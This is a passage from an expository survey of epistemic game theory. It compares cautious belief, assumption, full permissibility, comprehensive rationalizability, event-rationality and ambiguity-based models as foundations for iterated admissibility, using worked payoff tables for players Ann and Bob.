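This freedom allows D even when every type is cautious. In the following structure, Bob has one type, b, and all of Ann's beliefs are about his strategy together with that type.

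| Type | Primary | Secondary | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a₁** | C 0.7, R 0.3 | L | U |
| **Ann's a₂** | C 0.3, R 0.7 | L | M |
| **Ann's a₃** | C 0.5, R 0.5 | L 0.2, C 0.3, R 0.5 | D |
| **Bob's b** | U with a₁, M with a₂ and D with a₃, each ⅓ | | C or R |

Each of Ann's types considers C and R before L, so each cautiously believes that Bob is rational. Bob's type gives positive probability only to pairs in which Ann plays her best strategy, and these pairs cover all her strategies. The same is true at every higher order, since no pair drops out. Every type considers all of the other player's strategies, so everyone is cautious, everyone is certain of this, and everyone is certain that everyone is certain. The structure still allows all the iteratively admissible strategies, including D.

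In return, cautious belief gives up Strict Determination, the axiom under which a player who assumes an event can decide on the basis of that event alone. Type a₃ violates it. She is indifferent between M and D under her primary hypothesis. Under her secondary hypothesis, M is better conditional on Bob playing C or R, worth 4 · 0.5 = 2 against 2 · 0.8 = 1.6 for D, but D is better overall, by 2.2 to 2. So Ann would choose M if she looked only at what a rational Bob might do, but she chooses D because he might play L.

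Catonini and De Vito replace the axiom with a weaker one. It applies to options whose payoffs depend only on the others' strategies, and requires the player to prefer one option to another whenever the first weakly dominates the second within the event. M does worse than D against C, so it doesn't weakly dominate D against C and R, and Ann is free to choose D. Cautious belief is equivalent to this axiom plus the condition that every strategy consistent with the event matters to the player's preferences.

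The weaker axiom seems right for explaining iterated admissibility. Iterated admissibility compares strategies only by weak dominance against the survivors, so the notion of belief needs to guarantee no more than that. Also, a₃'s only reason to prefer M to D comes from a hypothesis that also includes L. It is hard to see why she should count the extra weight this hypothesis gives to R but ignore the weight it gives to L.

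The two approaches also define "infinitely more likely" differently. Catonini and De Vito use a definition that K. C. Lo published in 1999, in which a player considers E infinitely more likely than F if she would rather bet on E than on F however large the prize for F. Assumption is based on a definition from Blume and colleagues that uses conditional preferences. Under that definition, a₃ considers C and R each infinitely more likely than L, but does not consider "C or R" infinitely more likely than L. Blume and colleagues had noticed this possibility. Under Lo's definition, if two events are each infinitely more likely than a third, so is the event that at least one of them occurs.

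### From cautious belief to iterated admissibility

A player is *cautiously rational* if they are cautious and choose a lexicographically best strategy. Catonini and De Vito build the usual chain of beliefs from this definition. Each player is cautiously rational, cautiously believes that the others are cautiously rational, cautiously believes that the others are cautiously rational and cautiously believe that everyone else is, and so on.

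Four types are enough to see the chain at work in Game 1, where iterated admissibility deletes D, then R, then M.

| Type | Primary | Secondary | Third | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a₁** | L, b₁ | R, b₂ | | U |
| **Ann's a₂** | R, b₂ | L, b₁ | | M |
| **Bob's b₁** | U, a₁ | M, a₂ | D, a₁ | L |
| **Bob's b₂** | U, a₁ | D, a₁ | M, a₂ | R |

All four types are cautious, and each is rational with its best strategy. Bob's b₂ fails the first order of cautious belief because it considers D, which is never rational, before M, which is rational for a₂. It would pass weak belief, because its primary hypothesis is that Ann is rational. Both of Ann's types pass the first order because they consider only rational choices by Bob. At the second order a₂ fails, because its primary hypothesis is that Bob is of type b₂, which failed the first. Only a₁ with U and b₁ with L pass every order,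 so the chain removes R and then M, as iterated admissibility does.

Catonini and De Vito build such a structure for every finite game, with one type for each admissible strategy. If a strategy survives many rounds, its type has a long list of beliefs. The first covers the opponents' strategies that survive longest, the next covers a larger set of survivors, and the last covers all the opponents' strategies. Every belief except the last pairs each strategy with its own type. Stahl used these rankings in lexicographic rationalizability, and here they result from beliefs about the other players' caution and rationality.

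A structure built for the purpose proves little on its own, because leaving out types restricts what players may believe. The main theorem therefore concerns *terminal* structures. A type structure is terminal if every other structure can be mapped into it in a way that preserves each type's beliefs. Any hierarchy of beliefs that occurs in another structure then also occurs in the terminal one. According to Theorem 1 of Catonini and De Vito, it is enough for a structure to be terminal with respect to all finite structures:

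- The strategies consistent with cautious rationality and m orders of cautious belief in it are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility.
- The strategies consistent with the whole chain are exactly the iteratively admissible ones.

The universal type structure meets this condition and is also complete and continuous, so the whole chain can hold in a structure where RCAR is impossible.

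The proof maps the purpose-built finite structure into the terminal one. The terminal structure contains many more types, so the event that Bob is cautiously rational is much larger there. Cautious belief is not monotone, so Ann might cautiously believe the smaller event but not the larger one. This can happen only if the larger event is consistent with additional strategies that she did not consider early enough. In the finite structure, the strategies at each order are already all those that survive the corresponding round of iterated admissibility. The terminal structure adds none, so Ann cautiously believes the larger event too. If cautious belief were replaced by assumption, she would also have to cover the new types, and that requirement would eventually use up her list of measures.

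Other finite structures carry over less well. For example, in the outside-option game where Ann and Bob prefer different outcomes, the structure with one type per player supports Away and Right. But in a terminal structure, some type of Ann's expects Left and rationally plays Up. Bob's type then fails at the first order because it ranks Down above Up.

For structures that aren't terminal, Theorem 2 gives the counterpart of the 2008 result on RCAR. In any type structure, the strategies consistent with the whole chain form a self-admissible set, and every self-admissible set arises in this way from some finite structure. The proof gives each strategy in the set a type with two hypotheses. The primary hypothesis covers the strategies in the other player's set, each paired with its own type, and the secondary covers all the other player's strategies. The two hypotheses may overlap, so the proof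 doesn't need to add incautious types for the secondary one to put weight on.

### When caution is transparent

All types in both constructions are cautious, and Catonini and De Vito use this to strengthen the players' certainty about caution. A player *certainly believes* an event if every measure in the player's LPS gives it probability one. Caution is *transparent* if everyone is cautious, everyone certainly believes this, everyone certainly believes that everyone certainly believes it, and so on. Transparency is stronger than cautious belief because it puts no weight on incautious types at any level.

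Theorem 3 repeats Theorem 1 with this stronger condition. In a terminal structure, rationality, transparent caution and common cautious belief in both lead to exactly the iteratively admissible strategies, with each order of belief corresponding to one round of elimination, as before. The same is true if the modeller excludes incautious types from the start and uses a structure that is terminal among those with only cautious types. By Theorem 4, every self-admissible set can also arise when caution is transparent. The question that Brandenburger and colleagues left open about full-support types therefore has a simple answer once cautious belief replaces assumption and caution concerns only strategies.

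Making caution transparent can still change the prediction in a small structure. Catonini and De Vito give an example that uses the outside-option game and these six types.

| Type | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a₁** | Left with b₁ 0.8, Right with b₂ 0.2 | Right with b* |
| **Ann's a₂** | Right with b₂ | Left with b₂ |
| **Ann's a*** | Left with b₁ | |
| **Bob's b₁** | Up with a₁ 0.5, Away with a₂ 0.5 | Down with a* |
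| **Bob's b₂** | Away with a₂ | Up with a₂ 0.5, Down with a₂ 0.5 |
| **Bob's b*** | Up with a₁ | |

The starred types are incautious, and the other four are cautious. Types a₁ and b₁ each give some weight to a starred type, so neither is certain that the other player is cautious. Types a₂ and b₂ give weight only to each other, so caution is transparent between them.

If the players need only be cautious, Up is rational for a₁ and Away is rational for a₂. To cautiously believe that Ann is cautiously rational, Bob must consider both Up and Away before Down. Type b₁ does this and plays Left, but b₂ fails because it puts Up and Down on the same level. Only a₁ with Up and b₁ with Left satisfy the whole chain. If caution must be transparent, a₁ and b₁ are excluded at the start. Away is then Ann's only rational choice, so b₂ doesn't need to consider Up before Down. Type b₂ plays Right, a₂ plays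 Away, and both satisfy the whole chain.

Greater certainty about caution thus leads from the iteratively admissible outcome to one that shares no strategy with it. This happens because removing types also removes the strategies that only those types had reason to play, so Bob no longer has to take those strategies seriously. It cannot happen in terminal or complete structures, where enough types remain that making caution transparent leaves the strategies at every finite order unchanged. In these structures, the states that satisfy the stronger conditions are a subset of those that satisfy the weaker ones.

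### Why complete structures are not enough

Two of the three main theorems in the 2008 paper concern complete structures, which contain every relevant belief about the other player's strategies and types. Theorem 5 of Catonini and De Vito shows that a complete structure need not contain every hierarchy of beliefs. For every finite game in which each player has at least two strategies, there is a complete and continuous structure in which no state satisfies the whole chain of cautious belief.

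The construction sorts each player's types into numbered groups.

- Types in group 0 are incautious.
- Types in group 1 are cautious, but their primary hypothesis gives positive probability to the other player's being in group 0.
- Types in group k, for k of 2 or more, are cautious. Their primary hypothesis gives no probability to groups 0 to k − 2 and positive probability to group k − 1.

Every possible belief fits exactly one of these descriptions. An incautious belief belongs to group 0. The primary hypothesis of a cautious belief must give positive probability to at least one of the other player's groups, and the lowest such group determines the belief's own group. The types in each group can therefore cover all the beliefs of that description, so the structure is complete.

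But every type fails at some order. Types in group 0 fail immediately, because they aren't cautious. Types in group 1 take seriously that the other player is in group 0, so they don't cautiously believe that the other player is cautiously rational. Types in group 2 take group 1 seriously and fail one order later, and so on. For every finite order, some types reach it, and the predicted strategies at that order are still those that survive the corresponding number of rounds.

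The missing hierarchies include ordinary ones, such as those of a₁ and b₁ in the four-type structure for Game 1. These two types satisfy the chain at every order because each mainly expects the other. The complete structure has no counterpart to them. Each of its cautious types takes seriously a type with a lower number, so no two cautious types can mainly expect only each other.

Catonini and De Vito adapted this argument from *Iterated Dominance Revisited* (2020), where Friedenberg and Keisler discovered the same problem for ordinary probabilities. The paper constructs a finite game and a complete structure in which no state is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality. The classic theorem linking this condition to iterated strict dominance in complete structures is therefore false unless the structure also meets certain topological conditions. Friedenberg had shown in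 2010 that the theorem holds if the type spaces are compact and nearby types hold nearby beliefs, since a complete structure of this kind is terminal. A complete structure for lexicographic beliefs cannot meet both conditions. LPSs can be arbitrarily long, so the space of all of them is not compact, and a continuous map from a compact type space cannot reach every one.

This is a good argument for stating the theorems in terms of terminal structures. Terminality directly requires the relevant hierarchies of beliefs to be present, whereas completeness only requires the structure to contain every belief about its own types, and those types may be a peculiar collection. Modellers can also meet the terminality condition, because the universal structure exists.

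### Caution about strategies or about types?

The disagreement about incautious types is about what a cautious player has to consider. Brandenburger and colleagues require a cautious Ann to consider all of Bob's types, so if the structure contains incautious types of Bob, she must have some doubt that he is cautious. If caution requires her to consider only all of his strategies, she can be certain that he is cautious and still take every choice he could make into account.

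Admissibility is a rule for choosing strategies, and Bob's beliefs can affect Ann's payoff only through what he does. Once she has considered all his strategies, she has considered everything that could happen to her in the game. The wider definition still has some intuitive appeal, because if Ann considers every move of Bob's but gives no weight to his being careless, she does seem to have ruled something out, and he may in fact be careless.

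Catonini and De Vito define caution in terms of preferences. A cautious player strictly prefers one option to another whenever the first weakly dominates the second and the payoffs of both depend only on the other players' strategies. Every strategy in a game is an option of this kind.

The wider definition also depends on the topology of the type space. In *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019), Halpern and Pass credit this point to Catonini and De Vito. Keisler and Lee's structures show that a type can lose its full support while every hierarchy of beliefs stays the same. Such changes do not affect caution about strategies.

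These points favour the narrower definition for explaining what players will do, but they don't show that players should be certain of each other's caution. Theorem 1 allows them to doubt it and Theorem 3 does not, yet both lead to the same strategies in a terminal structure. Weak assumption also leads to those strategies, provided that incautious types are available. The states in which the conditions hold still differ. In the universal structure for the game with U, M and D, Ann can play D with transparent caution and common cautious belief, but in that case her type does not weakly assume that Bob is cautiously rational.

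### Caution in sequential games

Caution is harder to describe when players move in sequence, because a surprising move forces them to revise their beliefs. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper introduced *prudent rationalizability* for such games in 2021. They were interested in players who may discover new actions during play and so have good reason to be careful. Their procedure is a cautious version of strong rationalizability, which Pearce also introduced in 1984. Under strong rationalizability, players explain unexpected moves as rational wherever they can.

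*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) reformulates the procedure in terms of a player's beliefs. It allows *infinitesimal* probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. A player can then treat every strategy as possible and still consider some infinitely less likely than others, much as with an LPS. The central notion is *c-strong belief*. A player c-strongly believes an event if she cautiously believes it at the start of the game and continues to do so as long as the moves she observes are consistent with it.

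In the outside-option game, suppose Ann first chooses whether to stay away, and Bob learns whether she has entered. Let ε be infinitesimal, and suppose Bob initially gives Up probability ε, Down probability ε² and Away the rest. If Ann enters, he updates by Bayes' rule, giving Up probability 1/(1 + ε), which is almost one, and Down probability ε/(1 + ε), which is still infinitesimal. His expected payoff is 1/(1 + ε) from Left and only 3ε/(1 + ε) from Right, so he plays Left.

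If Bob had instead given Down probability ε and Up probability ε², he would expect Down after Ann entered and would play Right. C-strong belief rules this out. Away and Up survive the first round of the procedure, but Down does not. Entering is consistent with Up, so Bob must still consider Up infinitely more likely than Down after Ann enters.

In each round, De Vito keeps the strategies that are optimal at every point of the game under some belief of this kind. The player must also c-strongly believe, for each earlier round, that the other players use strategies that survived it. Each of these requirements is needed because c-strong belief, like cautious belief, is not monotone. Suppose a move is inconsistent with the second round's survivors but consistent with the first round's. A player who c-strongly believed only that the others use second-round survivors could explain the move as irrational.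 With both requirements, she must still explain it as the move of someone cautious and rational who has reasoned less far. This illustrates the *best rationalization principle*, under which players always attribute to others the most strategic sophistication that their past moves allow.

De Vito proves that, in finite games where players remember what they have done and learned, the strategies that survive each round are the same as those left by iterated admissibility in the game's strategic form. De Vito also proves that the definition of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper leaves the same strategies in each round. That definition uses ordinary conditional probabilities, and in each round a player's beliefs must give positive probability to exactly the surviving strategies that could have led to the current point. A belief that meets this requirement in a later round usually violates it in an earlier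 one, because it gives zero probability to strategies that had not yet been deleted. With infinitesimals, one system of beliefs can satisfy the requirements of all the rounds together, as a player's actual beliefs would have to.

A surprising move by Ann can also leave Bob unable to believe both that she is cautious and that she is sophisticated. He could suppose that she is sophisticated but incautious, or that she is cautious but has not reasoned very far. Under prudent rationalizability, he always keeps the belief that she is cautious. De Vito interprets this as a sign that the procedure treats caution as transparent, meaning that nothing a player does can lead the others to doubt it.

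This reading suggests what players must believe for the procedure to describe their choices, but it has not yet been proved as a theorem. Both equivalences relate procedures to each other and don't involve types or beliefs about beliefs. In November 2025, De Vito reported that he was working on a paper to show that a canonical model exists for hierarchies of conditional beliefs with infinitesimals. He expected the missing result to start from Theorem 3 on transparent caution, which covers only games where the players choose simultaneously.

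## Do other models of caution lead to the same strategies?

In the theories built on assumption or cautious belief, a player ranks hypotheses about the other players and chooses a strategy that is lexicographically best. Game theorists have also modelled caution by changing what players reason about, how they treat strategies they have eliminated, what they use to break ties, or how many beliefs they hold at once. Two of these models lead to iterated admissibility. Of the other two, one predicts sets of strategies, and the other can leave more or fewer strategies than iterated admissibility does.

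### Reasoning about sets of strategies

Asheim and Dufwenberg object that in Game 1 Bob has to rank D below M only because iterated admissibility eliminates D first. In Game 2, however, they do want him to rank D last. To get both results, they let him reason about Ann's choice set, the set of strategies she might choose, as in Samuelson's model.

Suppose Bob is certain which choice set Ann has. He holds a full-support LPS over her strategies whose primary hypothesis gives positive probability to exactly the strategies in her set. The lower levels can take any form. His own choice set contains every strategy that is lexicographically best under at least one such LPS. If he is unsure about Ann's set, he gives each candidate set a probability, spreads that probability over all the strategies in the set, and adds up the results to form his primary hypothesis.

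A set is *fully permissible* if a player can have it as a choice set when everyone commonly knows that all players form their sets this way. An algorithm finds these sets. It starts with every non-empty set of strategies and repeatedly removes each set that no belief about the other player's remaining sets can produce. In Game 1, certainty about the other player's set leads to these choice sets:

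| Ann is certain of | Ann's set | Bob is certain of | Bob's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L} | {U} | {U} | {L, R} |
| {R} | {M} | {M} or {U, M} | {L} |
| {L, R} | {U, M} | {D} | {R} |

The algorithm takes three rounds.

| Round | Ann's remaining sets | Bob's remaining sets |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | {U}, {M}, {U, M} | {L}, {R}, {L, R} |
| **2** | {U}, {M}, {U, M} | {L}, {L, R} |
| **3** | {U}, {U, M} | {L}, {L, R} |

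The first round removes every set that contains D, because no full-support LPS makes D best. The second removes {R}, which Bob could have only if his primary hypothesis gave D some probability. The third removes {M}, because both of Bob's remaining sets contain L, and Ann can always put enough weight on L to make U best.

The four remaining sets support one another in a cycle. If Ann is certain that Bob's set is {L}, hers is {U}. If Bob is certain that Ann's set is {U}, his is {L, R}. If Ann is certain of {L, R}, hers is {U, M}, and if Bob is certain of {U, M}, his is {L}. Bob has to rank D below M only if he thinks Ann's set might be {U, M}. If he is certain that it is {U}, M and D both lie outside it, and he can rank them either way.

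Game 2 takes two rounds. Ann's set is {U, M} whatever she believes, so it is the only set left for her after the first round. Bob's primary hypothesis must then give both U and M positive probability. L is worth 1 to him and R is worth only the probability he gives U, which is less than 1, so his set is {L}. He ranks D last because Ann always has a reason to include U and M but never has a reason to include D.

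Asheim and Dufwenberg prove that every finite game has at least one fully permissible set for each player, and that every strategy in such a set is permissible. Some permissible strategies, such as R in Game 2, belong to no fully permissible set. The model also has a solution in the game where Samuelson found that admissibility cannot be common knowledge. In that game, Ann can be certain that Bob's set is {L} and still prefer T to B, because a lower level of her LPS gives R positive probability.

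The algorithm often needs more rounds than iterated admissibility. In the outside-option game where Ann and Bob prefer different outcomes, it reaches {Up} and {Left} after five rounds instead of three. Ann's first-round sets are {Away}, {Up} and {Away, Up}. Bob can no longer have {Right}, which would require him to expect Down. Ann can then no longer have {Away}, because she can always expect Left with enough confidence to make Up best. Both of her remaining sets contain Up, so Bob must take Up seriously, which leaves him only {Left} and her only {Up}. Bob therefore concludes that Up is likelier than Down only after this reasoning about Ann's incentives, not directly from the fact that Down is dominated.

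In other games, full permissibility gives a weaker prediction than iterated admissibility. Asheim and Dufwenberg analyse a game in which Ann can take a pot of 1 dollar or leave it. If she leaves it, the pot grows to 2 dollars and Bob can take it or leave it. If he leaves it too, Ann can take 3 dollars or let Bob have them. Under iterated admissibility, Ann takes the first dollar and Bob plans to take the 2 dollars. Each player has one fully permissible set that contains only that strategy and a larger one that contains a second strategy as well. Ann's second strategy is to leave 1 dollar and take 3, and Bob's is to leave the 2 dollars. Bob can plan to leave them if he is certain that Ann will take the first dollar. If she surprised him by leaving it, he could expect her to give up the 3 dollars as well.

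However, this approach doesn't determine which strategy a player picks from a choice set, or which set the player has when there are several. Asheim and Dufwenberg suggest thinking of the sets as recommendations from private analysts, who may be the players themselves. The analysts' reasoning is then common knowledge, but nobody has to know which strategies the players finally choose.

Asheim and Dufwenberg (2003), in *Admissibility and common belief*, the published version, describe the players' preferences more directly. Everyone is certain, at every order of belief, that a player prefers one strategy to another exactly when it weakly dominates the other in one of two comparisons. One comparison covers all the opponent's strategies, and the other covers the union of the choice sets that the player considers possible for the opponent. In Game 1, if Ann thinks Bob's set might be {L, R}, she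 keeps both U and M because neither dominates the other. Her preferences are incomplete, since she neither ranks the two strategies nor regards them as equally good. Asheim and Søvik (2003), in *The semantics of preference-based belief operators*, point out that this characterisation needs incomplete preferences, which no single probability distribution or LPS can represent.

### Demoting strategies instead of deleting them

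Under iterated admissibility, a deleted strategy no longer affects any comparison. In *Comprehensive Rationalizability*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2019) propose a procedure that keeps eliminated strategies available for breaking ties. Each player holds an LPS that covers all of the others' strategy profiles, each at exactly one level. In each round, the player must assume that the others use strategies that survived the previous rounds. Eliminated strategies therefore move to later levels, which Heifetz and colleagues call demotion.

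They illustrate the difference with a variant of the game that Battigalli gave Brandenburger and colleagues. Ann's payoffs are unchanged, but Bob's now depend on what she does.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

Iterated admissibility again deletes L and then stops. Bob still has a reason to play C if he expects D, and to play R if he expects U or M.

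Under comprehensive rationalizability, Ann must consider both C and R before L, and she cannot return to them. As in the earlier version where all of Bob's types had full support, L then breaks any tie between her three strategies in favour of U, so she drops D. Bob must now consider U and M before D, and R is better for him against both. Ann therefore expects R and plays M. The procedure ends with one strategy per player, whereas iterated admissibility leaves three for Ann and two for Bob.

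Demotion can also leave more strategies. In another game, Ann has a fourth strategy, W, and Bob is indifferent between C and R when she plays U or M.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| **M** | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 4, Bob 1 |
| **D** | Ann 3, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 1 |
| **W** | Ann 5, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 2 |

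Iterated admissibility deletes L first and then W, which was good only against L. D remains, so C weakly dominates R, and once R is deleted Ann is left with U. Comprehensive rationalizability also starts with L, but then demotes D and W in the same round. Bob has to consider U and M first, and C and R are equally good against them. He may then rank D and W in either order, so D no longer rules out R. Both C and R survive, as do U and M.

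The theorem behind the procedure uses a stronger notion of assumption. A player *strategically assumes* an event if she assumes it and also attributes each strategy consistent with the event only to types for which the event holds. If Bob has a rational reason to play C, for example, Ann does not consider, at any level of her LPS, that he plays C irrationally. This rules out the secondary hypothesis that lets her play D in Brandenburger and colleagues' theory, where an incautious type of Bob plays C or R. Heifetz and colleagues compare her to someone who finds an unknown Dostoyevsky manuscript and gives not even an infinitesimal probability to a monkey having typed it. They prove that rationality and common strategic assumption of rationality can hold in the universal type structure for these beliefs, and that these conditions lead to exactly the comprehensively rationalizable strategies.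 As in Catonini and De Vito's work, caution covers the others' strategies but not all their types.

Every comprehensively rationalizable strategy is permissible. Comprehensive rationalizability also agrees with iterated admissibility in every two-player game in which at least one player has only two strategies. It therefore selects U and L in Game 1, and U, M and L in Game 2. In Game 1 it is open to the same objection from Asheim and Dufwenberg.

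Heifetz and colleagues also find that the two procedures agree in many economic applications. One is a vote among three options, a, b and c, in which the president's choice wins if there is no majority. The president ranks them a, b, c from best to worst, the second voter c, a, b, and the third voter b, c, a. Voting for a is the president's only admissible strategy. The second voter rules out voting for b, and the third rules out voting for a. Option a then wins unless the second and third voters both vote for c. They both prefer c to a, so they vote for c. Under both procedures, c wins, although it is the president's least preferred option.

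The case for comprehensive rationalizability depends on whether a player's hypotheses should overlap. Heifetz and colleagues interpret a secondary hypothesis as what Ann would believe if evidence contradicted her primary one. If she expects C or R and learns that Bob will play neither, only L remains, so it makes sense to use L to break the tie. But a secondary hypothesis can also express doubt about the probabilities in the primary one, as in Dekel and colleagues' example of a coin that is probably fair but may be biased. Cautious belief lets Ann play D because of this kind of doubt, and caution alone does not rule it out.

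### Breaking ties with impossible events

Barelli and Galanis (2013), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, give Ann an ordinary belief (a single probability distribution) and a separate list of events that she uses only to break ties. In their example, a football coach is certain that the opponent's star defender won't play, because he has a red card. Two of her strikers would do equally well against every line-up she considers possible, so she picks the one who would do better if the defender played. She breaks the tie with an event she regards as impossible, without changing her beliefs about the match.

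Formally, Ann has a belief v over Bob's strategies and a list of sets F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Fₖ, the last of which contains all his strategies. A strategy s is *event-rational* if it meets two conditions:

- s is a best response to v.
- Suppose a mixed strategy σ gives Ann the same payoff as s against every strategy that v considers possible. Then, for each set in the list, take the strategies in it that v gives probability zero. If there are any, s must do at least as well as σ under some distribution that gives all of them positive probability.

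The sets in the list have no order of likelihood, and s must pass every test. Because the last set contains everything, an event-rational strategy is always admissible. Because the sets are nested, each combination of belief and list has at least one strategy that passes.

Ann can now be certain that Bob is event-rational, and so give his dominated strategies probability zero, while still considering them when she breaks ties. Barelli and Galanis prove that in a complete type structure, event-rationality and common belief in it lead to exactly the permissible strategies. To obtain iterated admissibility, they strengthen belief to *validated belief*. A player has a validated belief in an event if she gives it probability one and her list includes the set of strategies consistent with the event.

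In Game 1, suppose Bob is certain that Ann plays U, so L and R tie. If his list contains only the set of all her strategies, the test uses distributions over M and D. R passes because some of these give D more weight than M. If Bob has a validated belief that Ann is event-rational, his list must also contain {U, M}, the set of strategies she can play if she is event-rational. Removing U leaves only M, and L is better than R against M, so R fails. If Bob instead gives M positive probability from the start, L is strictly better without the test. In either case, Ann expects L and plays U, as under iterated admissibility.

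Fewer strategies count as tied in this model than in comprehensive rationalizability. In the three-by-three game above, suppose Ann thinks C and R equally likely. U, M and D all give her 2 on average, but U gives 4 against one of them and 0 against the other, while D gives 2 against both, so she doesn't need to break a tie between U and D. She does need to compare D with a coin toss between U and M, which also gives 2 against both C and R. Against L, D gives 3 and the coin toss gives 2, so D survives. Heifetz and colleagues would have her compare D directly with U, which gives 4 against L.

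The same feature can restrict what happens in small type structures. Take a game with these payoffs for Ann:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

R is weakly dominated for Bob, who is indifferent among all his strategies if Ann plays U. Barelli and Galanis show that {U} with {L, C} is a self-admissible set, so common assumption of rationality produces it in some type structure, but common validated belief never does. If Ann excludes R, she can rationally play U only by assigning probability ⅔ to L and ⅓ to C, and then M and D have the same expected payoff as U. No other strategy, pure or mixed, matches M against both L and C, and the same is true of D, so neither has to pass a tie-breaking test. Any type that can rationally play U can therefore also play M and D. With an LPS, a secondary hypothesis could break the tie among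 the three.

Unlike common assumption of rationality, both of these conditions can hold at every order in a complete, continuous and compact type structure. The standard construction of all hierarchies of beliefs and lists produces such a structure. A type structure built on LPSs cannot have all three properties because LPSs can be arbitrarily long, but here each type has one measure and one of finitely many tie-breaking lists.

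However, the model does not explain where the lists come from. For Bob to satisfy m orders of validated belief, the definition requires his list to contain the set of Ann's strategies that survives each of the first m rounds of iterated admissibility. So although Bob never says that D is less likely than M, he has to run a test on M without D but never has to run one on D without M. Someone who shares Asheim and Dufwenberg's doubts about Game 1 could ask why he needs the first test.

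### A best reply to every belief

Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Strategic cautiousness as an expression of robustness to ambiguity*, let Ann hold several beliefs at once. They interpret this as ambiguity, meaning that she cannot settle on one probability distribution. As in Truman Bewley's theory, she prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well under every belief in her set, so her preferences can be incomplete. A strategy is rational for her if it is a best reply to each of her beliefs.

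Caution then requires only that one belief in the set have full support. She assumes an event if at least one of her beliefs has full support on it. In an infinite structure, that belief's support must cover the event's closure. These two requirements no longer conflict, because different beliefs can satisfy them.

In Battigalli's two-by-two game, both players get 1 unless they play Bottom and Right. Ann's set of beliefs can contain one that gives Left probability 1 and another that gives Right probability 0.01. Top and Bottom are equally good under the first, but under the second Top is worth 1 and Bottom 0.99, so only Top is a best reply to both. The set must also include every average of the two beliefs, but this adds no restriction, because a strategy that is best under two beliefs is best under any average of them.

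In a complete type structure, if players are rational and cautious and assume this of each other up to order n, the strategies they can play are exactly those that survive n + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility. If they assume it at every order, these are the iteratively admissible strategies. When the type structure need not be complete, assuming it at every order leads to self-admissible sets, and each such set arises in some finite structure. Replacing "assumes" with the weaker condition that at least one belief gives the event probability one leads to permissibility.

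Brandenburger and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, even though the type structures are complete and continuous and caution covers types as well as strategies. Unlike an LPS, a set can contain infinitely many beliefs, with a different one for each order if necessary. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin conclude that resolving Samuelson's problem requires several beliefs but no ranking of them. They add that experimenters can test for this kind of ambiguity, citing work by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl on incomplete preferences.

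But some sets of beliefs have no common best reply. Suppose Bob holds these two beliefs in Game 1:

| Bob's belief | U | M | D | Value of L | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann is cautious and rational** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Anything is possible** | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

L is the only best reply to the first belief and R the only best reply to the second, so the theory counts Bob as irrational whatever he plays. If the two beliefs were the levels of an LPS, he would choose L under the first and never consult the second.

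Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin call a type *decisive* if it has a common best reply, and their definition of rationality requires types to be decisive. They compare this requirement to Bayesian updating in games with several moves, where a player whose beliefs at different moments don't fit together may have no plan that is optimal throughout. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because Bayes' rule follows from a familiar account of how evidence should change beliefs, whereas Bob's two beliefs describe the same moment and there is nothing obviously wrong with holding both.

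A weaker definition would require only that no other strategy be better under all of Bob's beliefs. Some strategy always meets this requirement. But R would then be acceptable for Bob, since it is better than L under his second belief, and the argument for iterated admissibility would fail. The stricter definition excludes R by ruling out any Bob who assumes that Ann is cautious and rational but gives D more weight than M in his only full-support belief.

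The theorem still applies to some players. For each iteratively admissible strategy and each round of elimination, there is a belief that gives positive probability to exactly the opponents' strategies remaining at that stage and makes the strategy a best reply. The strategy is rational for a player who holds all these beliefs together, and a complete type structure contains such a player for every finite game. In Game 1, Bob is such a player if his full-support belief gives M at least as much weight as D.

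## Is there an epistemic justification of Pearce's own procedure?

A player with a full-support belief never chooses a strategy that is weakly dominated in the original game. Pearce's procedure can keep such a strategy, for example D in Game 3, so theories that require full-support beliefs cannot explain the procedure. No published theorem appears to state what players would have to believe about one another to choose exactly the cautiously rationalizable strategies.

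Pearce proposed cautious rationalizability seven years before Blume and colleagues published their theory of lexicographic beliefs. Samuelson mentions Pearce's procedure only at the end of his paper, where he suggests that common knowledge, rather than admissibility, may be the assumption to give up. He cites Dekel and Fudenberg's approach as one way to do this and calls Pearce's prescription somewhat similar.

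In the 1999 version of *Refinements of Rationalizability for Normal-Form Games*, Jean-Jacques Herings and Vincent Vannetelbosch start from three equivalent definitions of perfect Nash equilibrium, which differ in how they define best responses to small perturbations. Applied to rationalizability, they give three different concepts. One of them, weakly perfect rationalizability, lets players choose inferior strategies with very small probability. According to *The equivalence of the Dekel-Fudenberg iterative procedure and weakly perfect rationalizability*, this concept leads to the same strategies as slight uncertainty about payoffs. Both therefore support permissibility, which excludes D in Game 3.

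### Why the known conditions do not fit

In Game 3, Pearce's procedure leaves U and D for Ann and l for Bob, although U weakly dominates D by doing better against d. This result is neither a self-admissible set nor a weak best-response set, because both contain only strategies that are admissible in the whole game. RCAR and common cautious belief always lead to self-admissible sets, and common weak belief always leads to weak best-response sets, so Ann cannot play D under any of these conditions in any type structure.

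The strategies that survive Pearce's procedure form a self-admissible set if they are all admissible in the original game, which they may not be. They always meet the other requirements. By Hammond's stage-by-stage test, each surviving strategy is a best response to some full-support belief over the other player's surviving strategies, so it is admissible against them. If a mixture always gives the same payoff as a surviving strategy, every strategy in the mixture is a best response to the same beliefs and also survives.

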